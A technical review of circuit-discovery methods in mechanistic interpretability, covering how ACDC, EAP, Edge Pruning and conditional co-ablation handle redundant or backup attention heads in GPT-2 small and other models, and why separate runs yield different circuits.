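The removal test can also fail to detect a missing copy when the circuit contains a component that both copies depend on. The first section described a component s that feeds both duplicates, so removing a circuit that contains s disables the missing copy too. The same thing can happen downstream. On the OR gate, ACDC's circuit contains the edge from y to the gate and the edge from the gate to the output. Cutting both edges destroys the behaviour whether or not the circuit contains x, because x can reach the output only through the gate. This problem does not show up in the table because the test there leaves the gate's output edge in place.

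Damage from a removal may also have nothing to do with missing copies, so judging by damage alone can favor the wrong heads. Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small along with eight other heads. Accuracy on IOI was 71% when the eight were the documented backups, and 18% when they were the heads that AtP* with GradDrop rated highest, none of which was a documented backup.

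### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues recover missing copies by running each algorithm in both the noising and denoising directions. Noising finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every input of an OR or ADDER gate.

What an algorithm does with the remaining gate depends on how it searches:

| Method | Direction | AND inputs | OR inputs | ADDER inputs | Faithful? | Complete? |
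|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy (ACDC) | noising | all | some | all | yes | no |
| gradient (EAP) | noising | all | none | all | no | no |
| learned masks (Edge Pruning) | noising | all | some | all | yes | no |
| greedy (ACDC) | denoising | some | all | all | no | yes |
| gradient (EAP) | denoising | none | all | all | no | no |
| learned masks (Edge Pruning) | denoising | some | all | all | no | yes |

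A circuit is "complete" here if it passes the removal test, for which it needs only one input of each AND gate. EAP fails both criteria in both directions because it drops every input of one type of gate.

On Chen and colleagues' toy transformers, all three algorithms matched the table's gate columns in both directions. Where the table entry is "some", the algorithms kept one of the two heads.

They then combined the two directions in a different way for each algorithm:

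1. ACDC adds the rise in KL divergence from corrupting an edge in the clean run to the rise from restoring it in the corrupted run. It deletes the edge only if the total is below τ.
2. EAP adds the score from the gradient in the clean run to the score from the gradient in the corrupted run.
3. Edge Pruning trains two separate sets of masks, one for each direction, and averages them. Chen and colleagues avoid training on both objectives at once because the gradients can interfere with each other.

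In the two-token example, this leads ACDC to keep both duplicates. Corrupting x while y is on doesn't change the output. But in the corrupted run, restoring x switches the gate on and moves John's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives a KL divergence of 0.51. ACDC therefore keeps x, and later keeps y for the same reason. It still deletes an unrelated edge, because neither corrupting nor restoring that edge changes the output.

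The other two algorithms also give both OR inputs some credit, but less than ADDER inputs:

| Inputs | EAP: clean + corrupted | Edge Pruning: average masks |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 + 1 = 1 for each | 1 and 0.5 |
| AND | 1 + 0 = 1 for each | 1 and 0.5 |
| ADDER | 1 + 1 = 2 for each | 1 and 1 |
| unrelated | 0 | 0 |

The mask values apply when each training run ends with every mask fully open or closed and any rounding is done after averaging. The spare OR input then has an average of 0.5, so it is among the first useful edges removed if the user wants a very small circuit.

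### Labelling an edge by its gate

Running both directions also lets a researcher label edges. An edge that only noising finds is an AND edge, one that only denoising finds is an OR edge, and one that both find is an ADDER edge. A researcher who sees two OR edges into the same receiver has reason to treat them as possible substitutes, which a list of importance scores wouldn't reveal.

The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the two circuits match. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some ADDER edges, which are then mislabeled as AND. If it is too large, it includes weak ADDER edges that the noising circuit lacks, and these are mislabeled as OR.

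To measure the mismatch, they repeated the experiment from the first section, removing either one or two edges into the same receiver. The second removal should add little damage at an AND gate, so if it adds a lot, that suggests some edges labeled AND are ADDER edges. The mismatch was acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, and they assumed equal sizes in the rest of their experiments.

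Making the noising and denoising circuits the same size can cause edges to be mislabeled. The two circuits share their ADDER edges, so if their totals are equal, they must have equal numbers of AND and OR edges, even when the model doesn't. Suppose a task uses 60 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 40 ADDER edges. A perfect noising circuit has 100 edges (AND and ADDER), and a perfect denoising circuit has 60 (OR and ADDER). Enlarging the denoising circuit to 100 edges adds 40 that don't belong there, all labeled OR, so two thirds of the OR labels are wrong.

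Chen and colleagues report that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, and they attribute this to its greedy search. The AND and OR counts may instead be similar because the circuit sizes were matched. Their observation that OR edges mostly come from heads with the same function is better evidence that the labels are meaningful, since circuit size doesn't explain it.

### Results on GPT-2 small

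Chen and colleagues compared the combined search with noising alone on IOI, Greater-Than and a syntactic agreement task in which the model continues "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits with the same number of edges, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000.

To test completeness, they removed each circuit from the model. Removing the combined circuits did noticeably more damage than removing the noising circuits, measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, since it loses every OR input. ACDC and Edge Pruning already keep one of them, so they had less to gain.

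With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful, presumably because they lacked AND inputs. With EAP, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising circuits, since plain EAP can leave a gate with no inputs.

The completeness gain arises partly because the combined search optimises for something close to the test it later passes. When denoising is used to test a finished circuit, the circuit's edges carry corrupted values and all other edges carry clean ones. The removal test used in the search sets up almost the same situation.

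Denoising has an advantage over the removal test because it gives edges outside the circuit clean values saved from an earlier run, whereas the removal test lets the model recompute them. If s feeds both x and y, and the circuit contains s and x, the removal test also disables y and doesn't detect the missing copy. Denoising keeps y's saved clean value, so the OR gate stays on, which reveals the missing copy. Denoising also works when the circuit contains the gate's output edge, because that edge carries whatever the gate now computes.

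Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mostly theoretical, because the combined circuits and existing ones are similarly faithful, which makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. This seems too harsh, since their own theory predicts equal faithfulness when an algorithm adds a spare copy. Equal faithfulness is therefore no evidence against the method, and the EAP circuits did improve. But the concession also seems partly fair, because they don't show a use for the extra edges.

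They do suggest a use, which they leave for future work. Suppose one task needs a certain edge and another task works only without it. If the edge is an OR input for the first task, a researcher could remove it and that task could rely on the other input, so one model could do both tasks.

### Redundancy that both directions miss

The theory assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. In the earlier example, an OR gate with inputs x and y instead feeds an AND gate that also needs a third input, w. Corrupting x has no effect because y is on. Restoring x in the corrupted run switches the OR gate on, but the AND gate stays off without w. The combined ACDC therefore measures a total effect of 0 and deletes x. It then keeps y, because corrupting y now destroys the output. Searching in both directions here recovers no more than noising alone.

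Dormant backups cause a different problem. In the model where the primary x inhibits its backup B, the edge from B to the output carries 0 in both the clean and the corrupted run, so neither noising nor denoising finds it. Denoising does find the edge *into* B that carries the prompt's signal, because restoring only this edge in the corrupted run, where x is off, makes B output 1. But ACDC starts at the output, so by then it will already have deleted B's outgoing edge, and B can no longer affect the output.

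### Conditional co-ablation

A method that removes the primary before looking for its backup avoids this difficulty. Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, needs a researcher to name a set S of primary components, such as the three Name Movers. It then looks for heads that become more important once S is gone:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone, put it back, and record how much the logits changed.
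3. Remove all of S together and store the new logits.
4. With S still removed, remove each candidate as well and record how much the logits changed from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads from the largest difference to the smallest.

The size of a change is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts. Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift that affects all the logits equally, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. The method needs no gradients and no information about which answer is correct.

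The subtraction in step 5 separates several kinds of component. The table uses the squared change in a toy model's output as the size of each effect, with S containing only x:

| Candidate | Effect with x in place | Effect after removing x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| other input of an OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dormant backup of x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| other input of an ADDER gate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| other input of an AND gate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
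| unrelated component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the method finds both ordinary duplicates and backups, though it doesn't distinguish between them. It also finds them when the OR gate's output passes through other gates. For example, if the OR gate and w both feed an AND gate, removing x makes y essential, since w is on in the clean run.

A third copy outside S can hide the second. If x, y and z all feed the same OR gate and S contains only x, then removing y changes nothing because z is still there. Both y and z therefore score 0, though either would score 1 if S also contained the other. The IOI backups are easier to find because none of them replaces the Name Movers completely, so removing one still has an effect while the rest are present.

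### How well it recovers the IOI backups

In Gong and colleagues' ranking test, described earlier, conditional co-ablation ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. AtP* with GradDrop, the best of the attribution scores they computed on the intact model, did so 67% of the time. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model follows the Name Movers' activity reached 93%, but the heads selected this way do worse in the comparison below.

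The top of the list is less impressive. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and about six in the top 20.

Adding these top eight heads to an IOI circuit without the backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. This is how the result compares with the baselines:

| Heads added | Documented backups included | Incompleteness | Difference from removing the real backups |
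|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.47 | – |
| eight random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| heads that are active together with the Name Movers | 3 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP* with GradDrop on the intact model | 0 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| largest effect after removing S, without the subtraction | 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The incompleteness figure covers only one choice of K, the three Name Movers. It compares how far the logit difference drops in the circuit and in the full model when those heads are removed. Any heads that reduce the drop by the right amount will improve the figure, whether or not they are the model's real backups. The last row has the lowest incompleteness but includes just one documented backup, and the documented circuit has an incompleteness of 0.30, worse than the circuit with only four of its backups.

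The last column checks how closely each set of eight heads matches the documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed each set together with the Name Movers and measured how far the resulting logit difference was from the one they got by removing the documented backups. Conditional co-ablation came closest, but its distance of 0.99 was only moderately better than the 1.24 for random heads. The gap was larger when they compared whole output distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for conditional co-ablation and 0.47 for random heads.

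The choice of S strongly affects the results. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When these sets were used as S, the documented backups ranked slightly below average. One Name Mover alone worked as well as all three, but adding four unrelated heads to the three lowered the 94% to 74%. It therefore seems safer to leave a primary out of S than to include heads that don't belong.

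Testing the method on these backups is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues also found them by removing the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second list from the intact model, consisting of five heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but normally contribute little. Conditional co-ablation ranked these heads above the others 98% of the time. Three are documented backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, may be copies that Wang and colleagues missed.

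Evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues tested each method by removing the four strongest induction heads plus ten more that the method selected. Removing the heads their own method selected did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. But AtP* with GradDrop did slightly more damage on average across model families, and on IOI the size of the damage did not reliably indicate whether a method had found the backups.

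### Testing pairs, shuffling the order and searching again

Other remedies need no new scoring method, but the amount of computation they require varies enormously. Testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small is impractical, as noted earlier. Testing every pair of whole heads is feasible because it takes only 10,296 tests. It can reveal a backup as well as a duplicate, because removing the primary head switches the backup on. Neither kind of pairwise testing finds a set of three perfect copies.

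If S is known, it is enough to test each of its members paired with each candidate. For IOI this takes 567 runs of the model over the prompts, against 283 for conditional co-ablation, and it was slightly less accurate, at 93%. Testing pairs also misses effects that appear only when several primaries are removed. For example, if an OR gate has three inputs and S contains two of them, removing the third input along with either of those two changes nothing, but removing all three switches the gate off.

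Shuffling the order in which ACDC tests edges lets different duplicates survive in different runs. With two exact copies and a random order, the chance that five runs all keep the same one is about 6%. If a circuit needs only one of ten copies, it takes about 29 runs on average for every copy to survive at least once. Shuffling can't recover the dormant backup in the small model, because ACDC keeps the primary in any order.

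Recovering the copies requires combining every edge that appears in any run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which works well for finding stable structure but is poorly suited to finding duplicates. With two copies, a majority of three runs keeps just one. With three copies, there is a 22% chance that each run keeps a different one, in which case the majority circuit contains none of them.

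Removing the first result and searching again can find both duplicates and backups, but each round requires another full search. Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers this way. The choice of what to remove is critical. Punzo and colleagues removed whole animacy circuits and recovered almost nothing, but they may have disabled any backup along with the original.

Gradient methods also benefit from a second search. In the smooth version of the OR gate, x + y − xy, the slope for y is 0 while x is on and 1 after x is removed. On IOI, recomputing AtP* with GradDrop after removing the Name Movers raised Gong and colleagues' ranking figure from 67% to 78%. Subtracting the original scores raised it to 94%, almost the same as conditional co-ablation. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, and the choice of score matters much less.

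Methods that learn masks can instead add the removal test to the training objective, as DiscoGP does. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the same objective for audio models. Chen and colleagues object that such a term doesn't suit greedy searches, which don't use gradients, and doesn't label the gates. The first objection seems too strong, since ACDC can add any measurable penalty to its deletion rule, and their own combined version does something very similar.

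| Remedy | Cost | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairs of edges | 542 million tests in GPT-2 small | pairs of duplicates | three or more perfect copies, dormant backups |
| pairs of heads | 10,296 tests in GPT-2 small | pairs of duplicates, single backups | three or more perfect copies |
| shuffled ACDC | one full search per order | any number of duplicates, given enough runs | dormant backups |
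| new search after removal | one full search per round | duplicates and backups | copies that depend on a removed part |
| noising and denoising | about two searches | any number of duplicates | dormant backups, OR gates behind an AND gate |
| conditional co-ablation | two runs per candidate head | duplicates and backups of S | copies hidden by another perfect copy outside S |

The single-edge completeness test could supply the primary set S that conditional co-ablation needs. If removing an edge breaks the circuit but not the model, something outside the circuit can replace that edge, and the head it starts from is a natural choice for S. Conditional co-ablation would then identify the replacement component, which the completeness test can't do. Gong and colleagues leave the choice of S as a separate problem, so how well the combination works in practice is still an open question.

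## If runs keep different copies, is there one right circuit?

When a model contains exact duplicates, several circuits can be equally small and faithful. Which copy survives depends on the testing order in ACDC and on the masks' starting values in Edge Pruning, so two careful researchers can get different circuits from the same model. Researchers disagree about whether such circuits describe one mechanism or several, and about which to report.

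### Counting the equally good circuits

An OR gate with two exact copies has two smallest faithful circuits, {x} and {y}. Two independent gates have four, because either choice at the first gate can go with either choice at the second. With m gates there are 2^m, which is 1,024 for ten gates and more than a billion for thirty. If the gates have more copies, the total is the product of the number of copies at each gate, so three gates with 2, 3 and 10 copies have 60 circuits.

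The Hamming distance between two circuits is the number of edges that appear in one but not the other. If two runs keep different copies at a gate, each circuit has one edge that the other lacks, which adds 2 to the distance. With m gates, two runs that choose at random disagree at half of them on average, so their expected distance is m. The chance that 20 such runs all keep the same copy at a given gate is about 1 in 524,000. A researcher who kept only the edges common to all 20 would almost certainly lose both copies at that gate.

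### Distances between real runs

Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and averaged the Hamming distance between pairs of them. They did this for circuits from noising alone and for circuits from their combined noising and denoising search, then subtracted the second average from the first. These are the differences on IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
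|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The noising circuits varied more in every case, as expected if the combined search keeps both copies instead of picking one. If random choices between two copies explained all of the difference at 1,000 edges, it would correspond to about 22 pairs of copies for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning estimate may be too high because its combined version averages two sets of masks, which cancels some random variation even where there are no duplicates.

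Chen and colleagues attribute the growth in these numbers to larger circuits containing more OR gates. That may be true, but the differences grow roughly in proportion to circuit size, staying between 2% and 3.5% of the edge count for ACDC and between 8% and about 10% for Edge Pruning. There is therefore little sign that OR gates make up a larger share of the bigger circuits.

EAP's circuits differ least between runs, but this is not a strength. EAP scores both inputs of a saturated OR gate at zero, so it omits both in every run instead of choosing one to keep.

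### Searching for circuits with little overlap

Different seeds show how much circuits vary by chance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead searches for circuits that are as different as possible. It uses DiscoGP's edge masks and requires each circuit to work on its own, with every other edge carrying zero instead of a corrupted value. The paper calls such a circuit a sheaf.

The search first finds one circuit, R, in the usual way. It then trains a new set of masks with an extra penalty for reusing R's edges:

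overlap penalty = (λ / |E|) Σ pₑ, summed over every edge e in R

Here pₑ is the probability that the mask on edge e is open, |E| is the number of edges in the whole model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first run keeps only x at an OR gate. In the second run, keeping x adds a larger penalty than keeping y, so the working circuit with the lowest penalty keeps y. Both circuits need the edge from the gate to the output, because there is no other route.

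Chen, Jin and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on IOI, Docstring and six grammar tasks. On IOI, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. On the other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, pairs of circuits from runs with different seeds overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%.

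On IOI, the penalised circuits shared about twice as many edges as chance would predict, although the paper describes the penalised overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%.

The overlap was even smaller across 20 runs. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one IOI circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Most of this drop occurred even without the penalty, since 20 runs that differed only in their seeds shared just 20 of 6,560 edges. But this measure falls quickly as runs are added, even when they mostly agree. An edge that appears in 80% of runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20.

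In Pythia-160M, the search left 39 common edges out of 11,470 on IOI. These circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that many different circuits can do the task well.

### Are the low-overlap circuits duplicates?

Removing either of the two IOI circuits from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the circuits were interchangeable inputs to an OR gate, the remaining one would still have done the task. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, or each may work alone only because the rest of the model has been set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues present the circuits as alternatives that are both active when the model runs normally, but the removal results don't show two independently working copies.

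They also found a three-edge IOI circuit that raises a similar doubt. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which normally push the output *away* from the right name. Because only its value input is connected, the head may no longer be able to use the sentence to direct its attention. If it spreads its attention over all the names and suppresses each occurrence, it suppresses the repeated name twice, and the other name gets the higher score. This is speculative, but it would be a different procedure from the one Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

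The standard of success also affects how many circuits qualify. These circuits only had to rank the right name above one wrong name. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a similar task-specific objective and with KL divergence, which requires a circuit to match the model's whole output:

| Edge Pruning objective on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Lowest overlap between two runs |
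|---|---|---|---|---|
| task-specific | 320 | 35 | 644 | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 34.0% |

Many more edges recur when the circuit has to reproduce the full output, although the larger circuits may account for part of the difference. Shuffling the order of heads within each layer gave similar results for ACDC, which also uses KL divergence. Its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of these appeared in every run, so about half of a typical circuit didn't depend on the order.

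When the researchers banned all three edges of the tiny circuit, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. But they did find working circuits without those edges after splitting the task by the order in which the two names appear. This suggests that whether an edge is essential depends partly on how broadly a researcher defines the task.

### Different circuits without any copies

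Several circuits can give the same output even if no component duplicates another. Suppose five edges add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the right answer's logit, and a circuit needs a total of 5. The sets {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} each reach that total, and no two of them share an edge.

Chen, Jin and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on such coincidences. They treat each edge as adding a fixed vector to the model's output, then divide the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and give almost the same output. If the right answer scores far enough above the others, the small difference between those outputs can't change the prediction.

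The counting argument weakens as test prompts are added, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 components, which allow at most 2^156 circuits. With more than 156 prompts, the bound on the number of bins exceeds 2^156, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The proof also has to assume separately that the circuits match the full model, because two circuits can match each other without matching it. The theory therefore explains how different circuits could arise, but the evidence that they do arise in language models comes from the experiments.

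### Can different circuits share one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that differences between circuits are often weak evidence of how the model does a task. Its main experiment uses the copying task described earlier and changes only the words. The words come from one of four groups, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixed control group. ACDC extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

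In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits for different groups overlapped by 36.6%. Changing the words therefore added little to the already large variation between repeated runs.

Three tests examine whether the circuits nevertheless do the same thing:

1. Run a circuit on words from the other groups. Average accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower than on the circuit's own group.
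2. Start with the edges common to all five conditions, add the other edges from one circuit, and compare the improvement across groups. The improvement on other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on the circuit's own group.
3. Replace the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt that uses another group's words, and check whether the model now gives that prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a group worked no better.

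The second test is hard to interpret because the added edges may not all be specific to one group, as they are supposed to be. The improvements equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuits, which suggests that the test also added edges shared by three or four conditions. Those edges would likely help on other groups.

The third test may show little about how the model found the answer. In Pythia-410M, for example, the swap took place at layer 23 of 24, where the residual stream probably already contained the output word. Swapping it would then change the answer even if the groups used different routes in earlier layers.

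A control experiment gives more reason to trust the transfer tests. Researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules within one task, copying a word from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six models, removing components directly confirmed that the rules relied on different ones. The edges specific to one rule then didn't help with the other, and transfer averaged −6%. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

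Still, good transfer doesn't show that two circuits work the same way. At an OR gate, the circuits {x} and {y} both succeed on every prompt, even if x and y compute the result by different methods. The transfer results rule out the idea that each circuit is specialised for its own group of words, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests.

The edges that the circuits share are stronger evidence for a common mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a circuit's accuracy. But in every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap.

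Duplicates would produce this pattern. Suppose five circuits each keep one of two copies at random. All five keep the same copy only one time in sixteen, so the strict common core usually contains neither. But at least three of the five must keep the same copy, so the majority core always contains one. With three or more copies, this is no longer guaranteed.

The two papers' results are therefore more compatible than their titles imply. Both find that more than one set of edges can serve as a circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for circuits that differ from each other and accepts any that rank two answers correctly, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lets circuits vary and finds much of the same mechanism in most of them.

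### Noise in the scores

Circuits can also change between runs because the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured each edge's effect separately on many prompts, then divided the standard deviation of those effects by the size of their mean. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, this ratio was often about 0.5, so an edge's true effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt. With EAP, the ratio was often above 1.

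Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if an edge's score has a standard deviation half as large as its mean, and 10% if the two are equal. An edge whose average score is within a few percent of the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the sample of prompts changes, even if it has no duplicate.

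Méloux and colleagues tested this on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated prompts and 80% for paraphrased ones.

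The circuits also varied with the choice of method. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits from seven configurations of EAP and its variants were compared with a typical circuit, and the overlap was as low as 7%. These circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of the prompts. Because they reproduced the model's behavior so poorly, the low overlap isn't evidence that a task has many good circuits.

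Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction. The right circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. If circuits vary because the sample is small or the scores are inaccurate, better measurement could make them agree. Exact OR copies are a case of non-identifiability because x and y always do the same thing, so no number of prompts can give a reason to choose one over the other.

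Low overlap alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but removing the differing components together can. If one run keeps x and the other keeps y, removing both from the full model does about as much damage as the two separate removals added together when x and y are weak edges near the cutoff, but much more when they are duplicates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise notes that its own results can't distinguish redundancy in the model from the existence of several minimal circuits, and that doing so would require removing multiple circuits.

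### What a guarantee can cover

Formal guarantees don't settle the choice between copies. The greedy algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* guarantees a faithful circuit that would stop being faithful if any single component were removed, but at the OR gate both {x} and {y} are such circuits.

It doesn't even show that the circuit is the smallest, because an algorithm that tests deleting one component at a time keeps both cancelling components in Niels and Iván's example.

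A stability requirement has different weaknesses. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. Suppose a circuit has 70 fixed edges and 30 edges each chosen from a pair of exact copies. If every run chooses at random, the average overlap is about 0.74, so the circuit fails even though every run finds a perfect circuit. ACDC with a fixed testing order would pass because it keeps the same copy from each pair every time, and EAP could pass by omitting all 60 copies.

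### One circuit, all copies or a set of alternatives

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the difficulty of pruning to overdetermination, a long-standing philosophical problem about causes that Mueller discusses in the 2024 paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. An effect is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient for it, as when both inputs to the OR gate are on. Removing any one of them changes little, so a test that removes them one at a time can miss a real cause.

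Chen and colleagues cite the same paper on preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting. In the earlier example, the primary x preempts its dormant backup B.

These cases help to compare three things that a researcher might report.

One option is to report **a single smallest circuit**. This gives the simplest sufficient explanation and scores well on benchmarks that reward high performance with few edges. At the OR gate, the researcher reports {x} or {y}. Either one reproduces the model's output, but reporting {x} wrongly implies that removing x will destroy the behaviour. In the backup model, the smallest circuit may run through B, which does nothing when the model operates normally.

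One option is to take **the union of all copies**, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion and Chen and colleagues' combined search both suggest. At the OR gate, the circuit {x, y} correctly predicts the result of removing either input or both. But a list of edges alone doesn't show that the inputs are interchangeable, since an AND gate would have the same list.

Combining faithful circuits from separate runs can also produce an unfaithful one. In the backup model, one faithful circuit runs through x and another through B, and each outputs 1, as the full model does. Neither contains the edge through which x inhibits B, so x and B are both active in the combined circuit, and it outputs 2.

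Unions also include edges that appeared only by chance. The 20 low-overlap IOI circuits have about 930 edges each, but their union has 7,382, nearly a quarter of all the edges in GPT-2 small. A researcher would have to test which of these edges are real alternatives.

Chen, Jin and colleagues treat each circuit as one of many valid realisations, and Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a probability distribution over circuits. At the OR gate, the set containing {x} and {y} shows that either input is enough. Listing every circuit soon becomes impossible, since thirty such gates allow more than a billion circuits. But a researcher can give the same information by listing the required edges and thirty groups of edges, with one edge to be chosen from each group.

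The set is the same whether x and y are both active or y is a dormant backup, so it doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Recording which members are active in the clean run, and what happens when each one is removed, would distinguish them. Attaching a probability to each circuit wouldn't. If {x} and {y} each have a probability of 0.5, that could mean that both inputs are always active, that the model uses each on half of the prompts, or only that the search picks one at random.
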